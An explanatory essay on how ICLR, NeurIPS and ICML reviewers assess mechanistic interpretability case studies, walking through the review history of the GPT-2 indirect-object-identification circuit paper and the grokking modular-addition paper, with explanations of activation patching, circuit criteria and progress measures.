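# How reviewers at major machine learning conferences judge mechanistic interpretability case studies

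## What is a circuit case study, and how does a machine learning conference judge one?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A common type of paper in the field is the case study, which explains in detail one behaviour in one or a few models. Researchers submit many of these papers to three large annual conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In machine learning, acceptance at one of these conferences is roughly equivalent to publication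 in a leading journal in other fields.

### From a sentence to a circuit

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as most people would. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. It became a standard example after *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) described how GPT-2 small performs it.

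GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then adds two things to that vector. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward sublayer processes each position separately. In the notation of Rai and colleagues,

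$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the contribution of the attention heads and $f_i^l$ that of the feed-forward sublayer. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability of coming next. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads in all, and somewhere among them the information that "John" occurs twice has to reach the end of the sentence.

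A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. In the earliest work, the parts of a circuit were features, meaning human-readable properties that the network represents. Wang and colleagues and most later researchers instead use whole components, such as attention heads.

To find out which components matter, researchers use ablation, which removes a component's contribution. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero, but later layers may never have received that value in training, so any damage could come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Replacing the output with its average is less disruptive. For IOI, Wang and colleagues took the average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is repeated and keeps the grammar. However, an average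 can also be a value the component never produces. For example, if its values are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is at the centre.

Activation patching is more targeted because it replaces an internal value with the value from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) sets out the procedure. In the example, a researcher runs the model on "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John", and saves the output of one attention head. The researcher then runs the model on the original sentence, overwriting that head's output with the saved one. If the model's preference shifts from "Mary" towards "John", the head carries information about which name the sentence repeats. Since the two sentences share their names, grammar and topic, patching a head that deals only with those will have no effect.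 The researcher repeats the test for the other heads.

Because of that precision, a patching result describes only the difference between the two prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that it supports no claim about prompts outside the set tested. Patching a value from the altered sentence into the original run tests whether a component is necessary, while patching in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. If either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking one changes nothing, so a test of necessity misses both. A test of sufficiency misses heads that have to work together, because restoring only one does not restore the answer.

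All of this needs a measure of how far the answer moved. The usual choice is the logit difference:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 IOI sentences, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. The probability of the right name averaged only 49%, because a sentence like this has other possible continuations. Rai and colleagues recommend the logit difference because a component that raises both names equally leaves it unchanged, and because raw probability can miss components that push against the right answer. But the logit difference ignores every possible next word except the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off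 the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI as 79.7%. Different prompts or a stricter definition of success could explain why this is lower than 99.3%.

### Existing models and toy models

In many case studies, researchers look for a circuit in an existing language model. They typically pick a behaviour, such as IOI or the recall of a fact, and then use patching and related tools to locate the components behind it. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes this workflow as looser than full reverse engineering. Researchers choose the behaviour partly for convenience. IOI, for example, has a one-token answer that is easy to score, and researchers can vary the names, places and objects while holding the template fixed. Because nobody designed the circuit, they have no reference to check whether their explanation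 has left something out.

Other researchers train a toy model, a small network that learns an artificial task, so that they can study it completely. Addition modulo a fixed number is a popular task. Researchers can test every possible input, and they know the rule that generates the right answers, although the network may compute them in an unexpected way. The drawback is that toy models may differ from large language models in architecture, training objective, data and size, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out.

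How much that distance matters depends on universality, the extent to which the same circuits form in different models. If the same circuits do form, as Rai and colleagues explain, results from small models carry over to large ones. Otherwise, each model and each task needs its own investigation. A single case study cannot show how universal circuits are, whichever sort of model it uses.

### From submission to decision

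All three conferences review papers on OpenReview, a website that holds the papers, reviews and discussion. ICLR is the most open, and its 2023 round shows the steps of the review process.

Authors submitted anonymous papers by 28 September 2022. Each paper then went to an area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs a paper's reviews and recommends a decision. ICLR's *Area Chair Guide* set a target of three good reviews per paper, and the average was nearly four. Reviewers gave each paper an overall rating from a fixed list with no neutral option: 1 (strong reject), 3 (reject), 5 (marginally below the acceptance threshold), 6 (marginally above it), 8 (accept) and 10 (strong accept). Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview*, a compilation of OpenReview data, lists separate scores for correctness, technical novelty, empirical novelty and the reviewer's confidence.

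Authors saw their reviews on 4 November and had two weeks to write a rebuttal, a reply to the reviews that often includes new experiments. They could also upload a revised paper, though area chairs could ignore a revision that differed substantially from the original. Area chairs then met reviewers online to discuss borderline papers and wrote a public meta-review justifying each recommendation. They discussed the recommendations with more senior chairs, and authors learned the outcome on 20 January 2023.

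Paper Copilot lists 4,955 submissions that year and 1,575 acceptances, or 31.8%. The average score was 5.13 for all submissions, 6.59 for accepted papers and 4.63 for rejected ones. Authors withdrew 1,144 papers, most of them presumably after seeing poor reviews, and about 41% of the remaining papers were accepted. Scores did not fully determine decisions, since the lowest average among accepted papers was 4.00 and the highest among rejected ones was 7.20.

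ICLR has since grown to 19,525 submissions in its 2026 round, of which it accepted 27.4% (ICLR, 2026). Partway through that round's discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of authors and reviewers. ICLR then reset every score to its value before the rebuttal, froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs. Scores from that round therefore cannot be used to tell whether a rebuttal changed a reviewer's mind. For its 2027 round, ICLR set a paper deadline of 16 September 2026 and planned to release reviews on 29 October and decisions on 9 December.

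NeurIPS and ICML follow the same outline with different rules. Both use an overall scale of 1 to 6, so their scores can't be compared directly with ICLR's. In 2026 NeurIPS allowed authors to reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters. They could report new results but could not submit a revised paper, and the decision was still based on the original submission. ICML allowed a rebuttal, a follow-up from the reviewer and a final reply from the authors, each up to 5,000 characters.

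The conferences also differ in which reviews they make public. ICLR publishes the reviews of accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers, along with the submitted versions, so readers can compare a paper before and after review. NeurIPS and ICML publish reviews of accepted papers, and of rejected ones only if the authors opt in. Anyone studying how reviewers treat case studies will therefore find many rejected or withdrawn papers at ICLR, but mostly accepted ones at the other two.

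### What the conferences tell reviewers to value

ICLR's written guidelines allow reviewers to accept a paper whose explanation improves no benchmark. In 2023, ICLR told reviewers to ask what problem a paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the work contributes new knowledge of sufficient value. It added that a lack of state-of-the-art results is not by itself a reason to reject. ICLR repeated all of this for 2026.

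The other two conferences give similar guidance. In 2023, ICML advised reviewers that "small, interesting results can also be significant", and gave "it beats the state of the art" as an example of praise with too little substance to be useful. By 2026, it was telling them that improved understanding can count as originality without a new method. NeurIPS also includes deeper understanding among its criteria for originality, and reminds area chairs that new approaches cannot be expected to match the state of the art at first.

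NeurIPS now has authors choose one of five contribution types: general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, and negative results. It explicitly tells reviewers not to penalise theory papers for lacking experiments. But it has no type for papers that explain an existing system, so a case study will usually go in as "general", where reviewers consider both whether it advances understanding and whether it handles a difficult task better than earlier work.

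### Why an explanation fits the habits badly

Reviewers learn from examples as well as official criteria. ICLR's 2023 and 2026 guides contain the same two model reviews, both about a proposed reinforcement learning algorithm. The reviewer who wrote the favourable one wants performance graphs for more test environments and a comparison of running time with two rival algorithms. The other complains of too few runs and points out that an established algorithm did better on the video game Pong. These are good points to raise about a new method, but it is much less clear how they would apply to the circuit behind "Mary".

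A paper about that circuit does not change how well GPT-2 small performs the task, so its results cannot show an accuracy gain over a rival method. Its central claim is that certain heads carry out a certain computation, supported by a series of interventions. A reviewer can still reasonably ask for a baseline, a simpler or rival method whose result shows whether the new one adds anything. But the reviewer and the authors first have to agree on what would count as a competitor, whereas a paper on a new image classifier has obvious ones.

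Showing that a result holds broadly also takes a lot of work. Researchers can often test a training method on another dataset by running the same code, but they have to find a circuit again in each new model. Rai and colleagues note that patching components one at a time is slow and needs a person to guide it. Automation has made this a weaker excuse for narrow studies. Edge attribution patching, introduced in 2023, estimates the importance of all the components with two forward passes and one backward pass through the network, although someone still has to work out what the important components are doing.

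The rating scales add to the difficulty, because both NeurIPS and ICML give "limited evaluation" as their example of a weakness in a paper near the borderline. A study of one behaviour in one model has a limited evaluation by design, so a reviewer who reads the phrase literally could well give it a 3 or a 4 out of 6, however careful the analysis.

Such an objection may be justified rather than habitual, depending largely on what the paper claims. ICLR lets reviewers request new experiments that are limited in scope and help validate the paper's existing results. If a paper claims only to explain GPT-2 small, a request for a second model demands new content and goes too far. If it claims to show how language models in general identify an indirect object, a second model tests that claim, and a reviewer who asks for one is doing what the guide requires.

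## What did ICLR 2023 reviewers object to in the indirect-object-identification paper?

ICLR 2023 accepted the IOI paper, and the best-documented objections to it concern the gap between what Wang and colleagues showed and what they claimed. One reviewer pointed out that they had defined their task wrongly. The program chairs, who oversee the review process, asked them to justify or tone down some claims and to discuss the paper's limitations more critically.

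### The circuit

The authors proposed that GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John, Mary and the drink in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They attributed this algorithm to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. They made their test sentences by filling 15 templates, each with the two names in either order, with random first names, places and objects.

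The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. Path patching changes only what one head sends directly to a chosen receiver and holds the other heads at their original values, whereas ordinary activation patching lets a change to one head spread through every later part of the network. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated. If the logit difference drops, that route carries information the model uses to tell the two names apart.

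Wang and colleagues first tested the direct path from each head to the logits. Three heads in the later layers clearly raised the logit difference. A head assigns a weight to each position in the text, which determines how much it takes from that position. These three put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary". Wang and colleagues then calculated what the heads would output if they attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads Name Movers. Two other heads lower the score of whatever name they attend to, which may limit the loss when the model makes a confident mistake.

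The next step was to find out why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Path patching turned up four heads that attend to the second "John" and steer the Name Movers away from that name. The authors called them S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject. These heads send two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first occurred. By patching in outputs from sentences with different names or swapped positions, the authors could change each signal separately. The results roughly fit a sum:

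$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 if the two names are swapped. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because random damage to the network would weaken its answer but would be unlikely to reverse it so fully.

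One step earlier in the circuit, the authors found the heads that detect the repetition. Some attend from the second "John" directly to the first. Others are induction heads, already known from earlier research, which attend to whatever followed the current token the last time it occurred. Induction heads normally help a model continue a repeated sequence, but here they supply the position of the first "John".

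The last class, the Backup Name Movers, was a surprise. When the authors removed all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They added the eight strongest of these heads to the circuit and acknowledged that the cut-off was arbitrary.

| Class | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
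| Duplicate Token | 3 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same thing by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over when the Name Movers are missing |

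### How well the circuit passed its tests

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a good circuit. $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model, and $F(C)$ is the same quantity for the circuit alone, with every head outside it replaced by its average output.

A circuit $C$ is faithful to the full model $M$ only if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ is the logit difference. This gap was 0.46, and the full model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of it.

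Completeness requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. For any set of heads $K$ in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. If the model has a spare mechanism that the circuit leaves out, removing the main one will break the circuit but not the model. "Interpretability in the Wild" reports that the circuit did well when random sets of heads or whole classes of heads were removed. But a search for the most damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the paper could not explain most of these sets.

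Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, "Interpretability in the Wild" reports a situation in which removing that head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This threshold is low, though it rules out heads that do nothing.

The authors also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so faithfulness alone would give no reason to prefer the larger circuit. The simpler circuit did worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but the search for damaging sets found large completeness gaps in both circuits.

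Finally, they used the explanation to make a prediction. If the model looks for a name that occurs only once, a second mention of "Mary" should confuse it. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead lowered the figure to 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not itself the problem. They conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

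### Ranking "Mary" above "John"

Lawrence Chan, a researcher who helped the authors write their rebuttals, described the reviews in a retrospective on the paper. The criticism that most impressed Chan came from an anonymous reviewer, jy1a, who posted a review and later a response to the rebuttal.

This reviewer objected to the definition of IOI. The paper defined the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", which most readers would take to mean that the model gives "Mary" a high probability. The experiments measured whether "Mary" scored higher than "John", which can be true even when "Mary" is unlikely. GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of only 49% on average. A model that gave "Mary" a probability of 0.0035% and "John" 0.0001% would have about the same logit difference as GPT-2 small, but would almost never write "Mary".

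The experiments could not support the stronger claim, however it was worded. When Wang and colleagues removed a head, they replaced its output with an average over sentences that also end where a name should come next. That average keeps any information that a name is due, so heads outside the circuit still supply it after they are removed. Wang and colleagues also left all the feed-forward sublayers in place, although the model cannot do the task if all those after the first are removed. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names once other parts of the network have led it to expect a name. That is still an interesting result, but it is narrower than an explanation of why the model writes "Mary".

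The preprint of 1 November 2022 reports both the logit difference and the 49% probability, so a careful reader could have worked out which one the circuit accounts for. But the introduction and the task description both define IOI as predicting the right name. Chan thought the reviewer was correct, and recalled that the authors clarified the definition only near the end of the process, thanks to one of the critical reviewers.

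### Relying on an average

The same reviewer questioned the mean logit difference. If a circuit overshoots the model on some sentences and falls short on others, the errors can cancel in the average, whereas a mean absolute difference would count them all.

Chan accepted much of the criticism but defended the mean as the right measure for the task as the paper defined it, and for many other purposes. Chan argued that a researcher who tried to reproduce every variation in a model's output would have to explain noise and, in the extreme case, the behaviour of a randomly initialised network that does nothing interesting. Chan still thought the circuit was probably overfitted to this measure, and noted that it does badly on the absolute difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) later supported this view, reporting that the circuit is faithful on average but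 not on many individual prompts.

How serious this is depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small usually gets the right answer can reasonably study the average, but explaining why a model sometimes fails requires an account that covers the failures, as Chan acknowledged. The authors knew that the logit difference varied considerably between sentences, with a standard deviation of about 40%, and had no good explanation for it. They suspected that the model uses slightly different circuits for different templates. If so, the 26 heads are an account of the typical case, and the reviewer was right to doubt that they explain the model's answer to any particular sentence.

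### What the chairs asked for

In a comment that Chan quoted, the program chairs said that two major concerns among the reviewers were a thin limitations section and "a few not-well supported/overstated claims". They asked for a stronger, more critical discussion of limitations and for substantial rewriting to justify the claims or stop overstating them. In that passage, the chairs did not ask for a second model, a larger model or a comparison with a rival method, although individual reviewers may have.

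The complaint about limitations looks fair when set against the November preprint. In its discussion section, Wang and colleagues listed two limitations. They did not understand several components, including the feed-forward sublayers and what makes the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do, and GPT-2 small was orders of magnitude smaller than the best language models of the time. Elsewhere they admitted other gaps, such as skipping some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time. But the discussion did not mention that they had picked an unusually easy task, that the result might depend on the choice of measure, or that the circuit does not explain why the model expects a name at all.

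Chan did not specify which claims the chairs had in mind, but the preprint contains at least two plausible candidates. It says that its criteria "ensure structural correspondence" between circuit and model, even though the circuit failed the hardest test of completeness. It also presents the work as evidence that large models can be understood mechanistically, although it describes the model studied as small. The preprint could have kept both claims in a weaker form, by describing the criteria as partial checks and the success in GPT-2 small as a reason to try the approach on a larger model.

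### Which changes came from the reviewers?

Several versions of the paper's abstract survive, and it would be easy to treat the differences between them as the effect of peer review. Wang and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS 2022 workshop with an abstract that describes a circuit of 28 heads. Their ICLR abstract and the proceedings record have the same text. The preprint differs in several places:

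| | Workshop, ICLR and proceedings abstracts | Preprint of 1 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 28 | 26 |
| Description of the task | A natural language task "that requires logical reasoning" | A natural language task |
| Methods | Causal interventions and projections, among others | A combination of approaches relying on causal interventions |
| Larger models | The work is "opening opportunities" to scale up | The work is "pointing toward opportunities" to scale up |

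The preprint is the more cautious of the two. It no longer credits GPT-2 small with logical reasoning, and it makes slightly more modest claims about larger models. The reviews cannot have prompted these changes. Although ICLR scheduled its main review period for 12 to 24 October, it released the reviews to authors on 4 November, three days after the date of the preprint. The authors may have been responding to comments from colleagues, several of whom they thank in the preprint.

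Oddly, the published record has the older-looking text, probably because the authors entered the abstract when they submitted the paper in September and nobody updated it later. Whatever the reason, the official abstract still contains the phrase about logical reasoning, so it is no evidence that the reviewers made the authors more careful.

Other improvements also predate the reviews. In earlier versions, the authors had replaced heads with their average output over IOI sentences. Every IOI sentence contains a repeated name, so the average still carried the information that some name was repeated, and replacing the heads that detect repetition seemed to make little difference. The authors noticed the mistake and switched to sentences with three different names. The November preprint already includes this correction, the comparison with a simpler circuit, and a brief look at GPT-2 medium,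 a larger model in the same family. Reviewers often ask for additions like these, so someone who saw only the final paper might assume they had done so here.

The revised definition of the task is the change most likely to have come from review. The preprint still has the definition that jy1a criticised, which fits Chan's recollection that the correction came late. The authors could revise the submission until 18 November and, after it was accepted, had until 1 March 2023 to submit a final version. If the chairs made their request along with the decision in January, the authors could only have met it in that final version.

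Chan also recalled that the review process had significantly moderated other strong claims, but did not say which. Chan was involved, and the authors thank Chan for feedback in the preprint. But Chan was helping them answer these criticisms and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how good the criticisms were. Authors and their helpers more often complain about critical reviewers than praise them.

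### Chan's and Nanda's assessments

Chan was impressed that an anonymous reviewer had found a real error in the definition and then raised a substantive point about the measure. Chan cited this episode, along with a paper on adversarial training from Redwood Research, where most of the IOI authors worked, as one reason for thinking better of the existing system of academic peer review.

Chan had further reservations about the paper, but did not attribute them to the reviewers. One was about the choice of task, IOI, which the authors had picked largely because it was crisp and algorithmic. They called this approach "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching where the light is good. Chan thought some work of this kind was valuable, and understandable in such an early study, but still counted it as a weakness. Much of what a language model does may depend on loose heuristics,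 memorised text and statistics about which words tend to follow one another. Chan suspected that the field had neglected these partly because its best-known early papers studied tidy algorithms.

A second reservation was that the circuit was probably incomplete. Chan based this on causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which researchers replace every part of the computation that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant. Reviewers could not have asked for this test, because the IOI work helped inspire it. But they could have suspected a problem without it, because the paper reported large completeness gaps.

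Chan also warned that a high percentage can make an explanation look better than it is. Suppose that random guessing gives a prediction error of 10 nats (a unit of log loss), the full model gets this down to 2.1, and the part that researchers have explained gets it down to 2.6. They can then report that they have recovered 93.7% of the improvement:

$$\frac{10 - 2.6}{10 - 2.1} \approx 0.937$$

But a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might also reach 2.6, and then the missing 6.3% could include everything that distinguishes the large model from the small one. Chan presented this as a problem for circuit research in general, and it limits how much the 87% figure for IOI should reassure anyone.

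Neel Nanda, co-author of the guide to activation patching, was more enthusiastic and called the paper one of the best interpretability papers of 2022. Nanda valued the decision to study a narrow set of sentences. A single component may do different jobs in different contexts, and a narrow set lets researchers focus on one. Nanda considered this less ambitious and less useful than explaining a component's behaviour on all text, but much easier, and perhaps sufficient for tasks such as debugging a model's failures.

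Nanda also argued that one model can be enough to show that something can happen in a language model, and the paper revealed unexpected phenomena, such as backup heads that take over when others are missing and heads that push against the right answer. This is a good defence of the backup heads as a discovery, but it gives less support to the authors' broader hope that what they found in GPT-2 small is likely to occur elsewhere. Nanda also thought that the line of work the paper had started, finding one circuit after another, was reaching diminishing returns, though a collection of at least ten circuits in small and medium-sized models would still be worth having.

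Despite this praise, Nanda did not find the paper easy to read and usually recommended other resources to people who wanted to learn its techniques. Nanda guessed that it had "suffered somewhat from trying to conform to peer review". The reviews cannot be the whole reason, because the preprint was already dense before the authors saw them, with three formal criteria, a new patching algorithm and many pages of appendices. But they had been writing for a conference from the start, and may well have made it dense to suit what they expected reviewers to want.

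## How was a study of a toy model accepted at the same conference?

ICLR 2023 also accepted a case study of a network that can only add. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer learns addition modulo 113. ICLR gave the paper an oral presentation and placed it in the top 25% of accepted papers. It had two advantages over the IOI study. Its explanation accounts for nearly everything the network does, and the paper addressed a puzzle that other machine learning researchers were already arguing about.

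### Grokking

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI described a pattern they called grokking in small networks trained on arithmetic and similar tasks. A network would first memorise its training examples and fail on all others. If training continued long enough on the same examples, it would abruptly learn to answer the others too.

Nanda and colleagues reproduced grokking in a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 feed-forward neurons. They trained it on addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network went through 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers 40,000 times, and the researchers tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until about the 10,000th pass and then rose to nearly 100%. The researchers used weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's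 weights unless larger ones help it fit the training examples. Without this or some similar pressure, the network never grokked.

### Addition as rotation

The network had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle. Addition modulo 12 works this way on a clock face. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. These angles add up to 480°, which is a full turn plus 120°. The full turn doesn't change the position, so the answer is the number at 120°, which is 4.

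The network also needs a score for every possible answer. For each candidate, it in effect rotates back by that number and takes the cosine of the angle that remains. For 4 the remaining angle is 0° and the score is 1. For 5 the angle is 30° and the score 0.87, and for 10 the angle is 180° and the score −1. In general, the score for a candidate $c$ is

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

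where $k$ is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step goes.

On a single circle, the right answer leads only narrowly, and the lead is far narrower with 113 positions than with a clock's 12. The network solves this by adding the scores from several circles. On the clock, $k = 5$ moves each hour by 150° instead of 30°. The wrong answer 5 then scores −0.87, which cancels its 0.87 from the first circle, while the right answer scores 1 on both. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which they called its key frequencies.

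Looking up the sine and cosine of each number is easy, because the network only has to store 113 values. The hard part is combining two numbers:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

This means multiplying something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$, which the attention heads and feed-forward neurons do together. Nanda said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that it took a week and a half of staring at the weights to find the algorithm, and another week or two to refine it.

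### Removing everything else

Such an exact explanation makes many predictions, and the researchers could check them on every possible input. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. They then altered the network in several ways and measured its loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answer more confidently:

| Change to the network | Loss |
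|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the key frequencies | 5.27 |

The last change made the network perform worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of about 4.7. Removing everything except the key frequencies improved the network's performance. This is stronger evidence than the IOI circuit's 87%, because it suggests that the researchers had removed noise and kept the whole mechanism.

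They repeated the analysis on four networks with different random starting weights. Each network used its own three or four key frequencies, and the loss again fell when they removed all other frequencies. They also varied the number of layers, the modulus and the amount of training data. Every network that they trained with weight decay and that generalised used some version of the same algorithm.

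### Two measures of hidden progress

A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly before a sudden change in a network's behaviour. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study of sparse parities, a task in which the answer depends on a few bits of a longer input. Nanda and colleagues defined two such measures for modular addition:

- **Restricted loss** is the network's loss when only the key frequencies (and a constant) remain in its logits. If the rotation circuit is forming underneath the memorised answers, restricted loss falls before the ordinary test loss does.
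- **Excluded loss** is its loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are missing. Their removal should barely affect a network that has only memorised the pairs, so a rise means that the network has come to depend on the rotation circuit.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. From 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers and the test loss suddenly dropped. The network had therefore learned to add long before its answers improved, and they seemed to improve suddenly because the memorised answers had been interfering until then. Nanda acknowledged to AXRP that the phases overlap somewhat, because restricted loss keeps falling during the last phase.

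These measures explain a past leap better than they predict a future one. To calculate them, researchers need the key frequencies, which they find by analysing the finished network. The measures also have no threshold that marks when the leap will happen. While ICLR was still reviewing the paper, Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Nanda about predicting sudden changes. Nanda took this as a criticism that a progress measure without a threshold may not be much good, and he agreed with it. The published paper lists the missing threshold as a limitation, but the authors already knew about it, so a reviewer may not have needed to point it out.

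### From blog post to conference paper

Nanda first published the work in August 2022 as a blog post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. The post already had the rotation algorithm, the five frequencies, the 95% figure, excluded loss and an early form of restricted loss under the name "trig loss". The paper differs mainly in its emphasis and in how many networks it covers:

| | Blog post | Published paper |
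|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Grokking comes from sudden changes in training, limited data and pressure towards simpler solutions | Reverse engineering a network can yield progress measures |
| Modular addition networks analysed | One in detail | The same one, plus many variants |
| Added measure | | The Gini coefficient, which tracks how few frequencies the network relies on |
| Other toy tasks | Main text | Appendix |
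| Speculation about why circuits form suddenly | Main text | Appendix |
| Relevance to AI alignment | Its own section | Replaced by a discussion of emergent behaviour in larger models |

The paper's statement of contributions credits co-authors with much of this. Chan added the Gini coefficient and the analysis of other networks, and Jacob Steinhardt suggested building the paper around progress measures. That focus predates the reviews, since it is already in the abstract that Nanda and colleagues submitted to ICLR. They also wrote there that reverse engineering can be "invaluable" for understanding training. In the final abstract, they dropped that word and described the three phases instead. A reviewer may have prompted this change, but they could equally have made it on their own.

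In a later review of the work, Nanda recalled that submitting it to ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, and gave Chan most of the credit. Nanda also found the process tedious and said that some of the more interesting speculation had ended up in Appendix E. Nanda had earlier told AXRP that preparing the submission meant "crafting a narrative", and found the chosen narrative less compelling than others.

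Appendix E is about how a circuit can form when each of its parts is useless without the others. An induction head, for example, depends on another head that copies information from the previous token. One possible answer is that weak versions of both heads exist by chance at the start of training and strengthen each other, slowly at first and then very quickly. The idea is appealing, but Nanda had labelled it as speculation in the blog post too, so an appendix seems a reasonable place for it.

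### Did it help to answer an existing question?

Nanda thinks the work was influential because people cared about grokking for reasons unrelated to interpretability, and because grokking happened to be unusually easy to study with interpretability methods. This is an inference about why the work had an impact, and Nanda did not quote any ICLR reviewer to support it.

It plausibly explains the paper's success at ICLR as well. By the September 2022 deadline, other researchers had already proposed several causes of grokking. One was that the network moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. The progress measures moved steadily, which counts against this. Another was a training instability known as the slingshot mechanism, but many of the one-layer networks grokked without it. A reviewer with no interest in circuits could therefore see what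 the paper added. ICLR accepted another paper about grokking, *Omnigrok*, in the same round.

Still, a paper could be accepted without addressing an existing puzzle. The IOI paper was, and ICML accepted another, *A Toy Model of Universality*, later in 2023. In it, Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied a broader family of arithmetic-like tasks to find out whether different networks learn the same circuits, a question that mattered mainly to people already working on interpretability. Grokking may have helped Nanda and colleagues' paper reach the top 25%, but so may its unusually complete evidence. The two are hard to separate because the same tiny network made both possible.

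### The case against toy models

The obvious objection to the study is that nobody needs a transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Nanda came to share much of this view, and later called research on algorithmic tasks "largely played out". The Fourier techniques are of little use on most real models, and even a one-layer language model is much harder to interpret than this network. Nanda also thought that people read too much into grokking, which requires many passes over the same data and just the right settings. The paper's results support the point about settings. Networks grokked when trained on 30–50% of the pairs, generalised immediately with 60% or more, and never generalised within 40,000 passes with 20% or less. In more recent experiments on a transformer with about 12,000 parameters, even changing the number of processor threads affected whether some runs grokked.

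Another criticism is that toy problems are a different, easier kind of problem. A person can write a program for modular addition in one line, so finding that program inside a network may not help much with tasks that nobody knows how to program. Defenders reply that scientists have often used simple problems to develop theories that later worked on real ones. That is true, but it doesn't show which toy problems will be useful.

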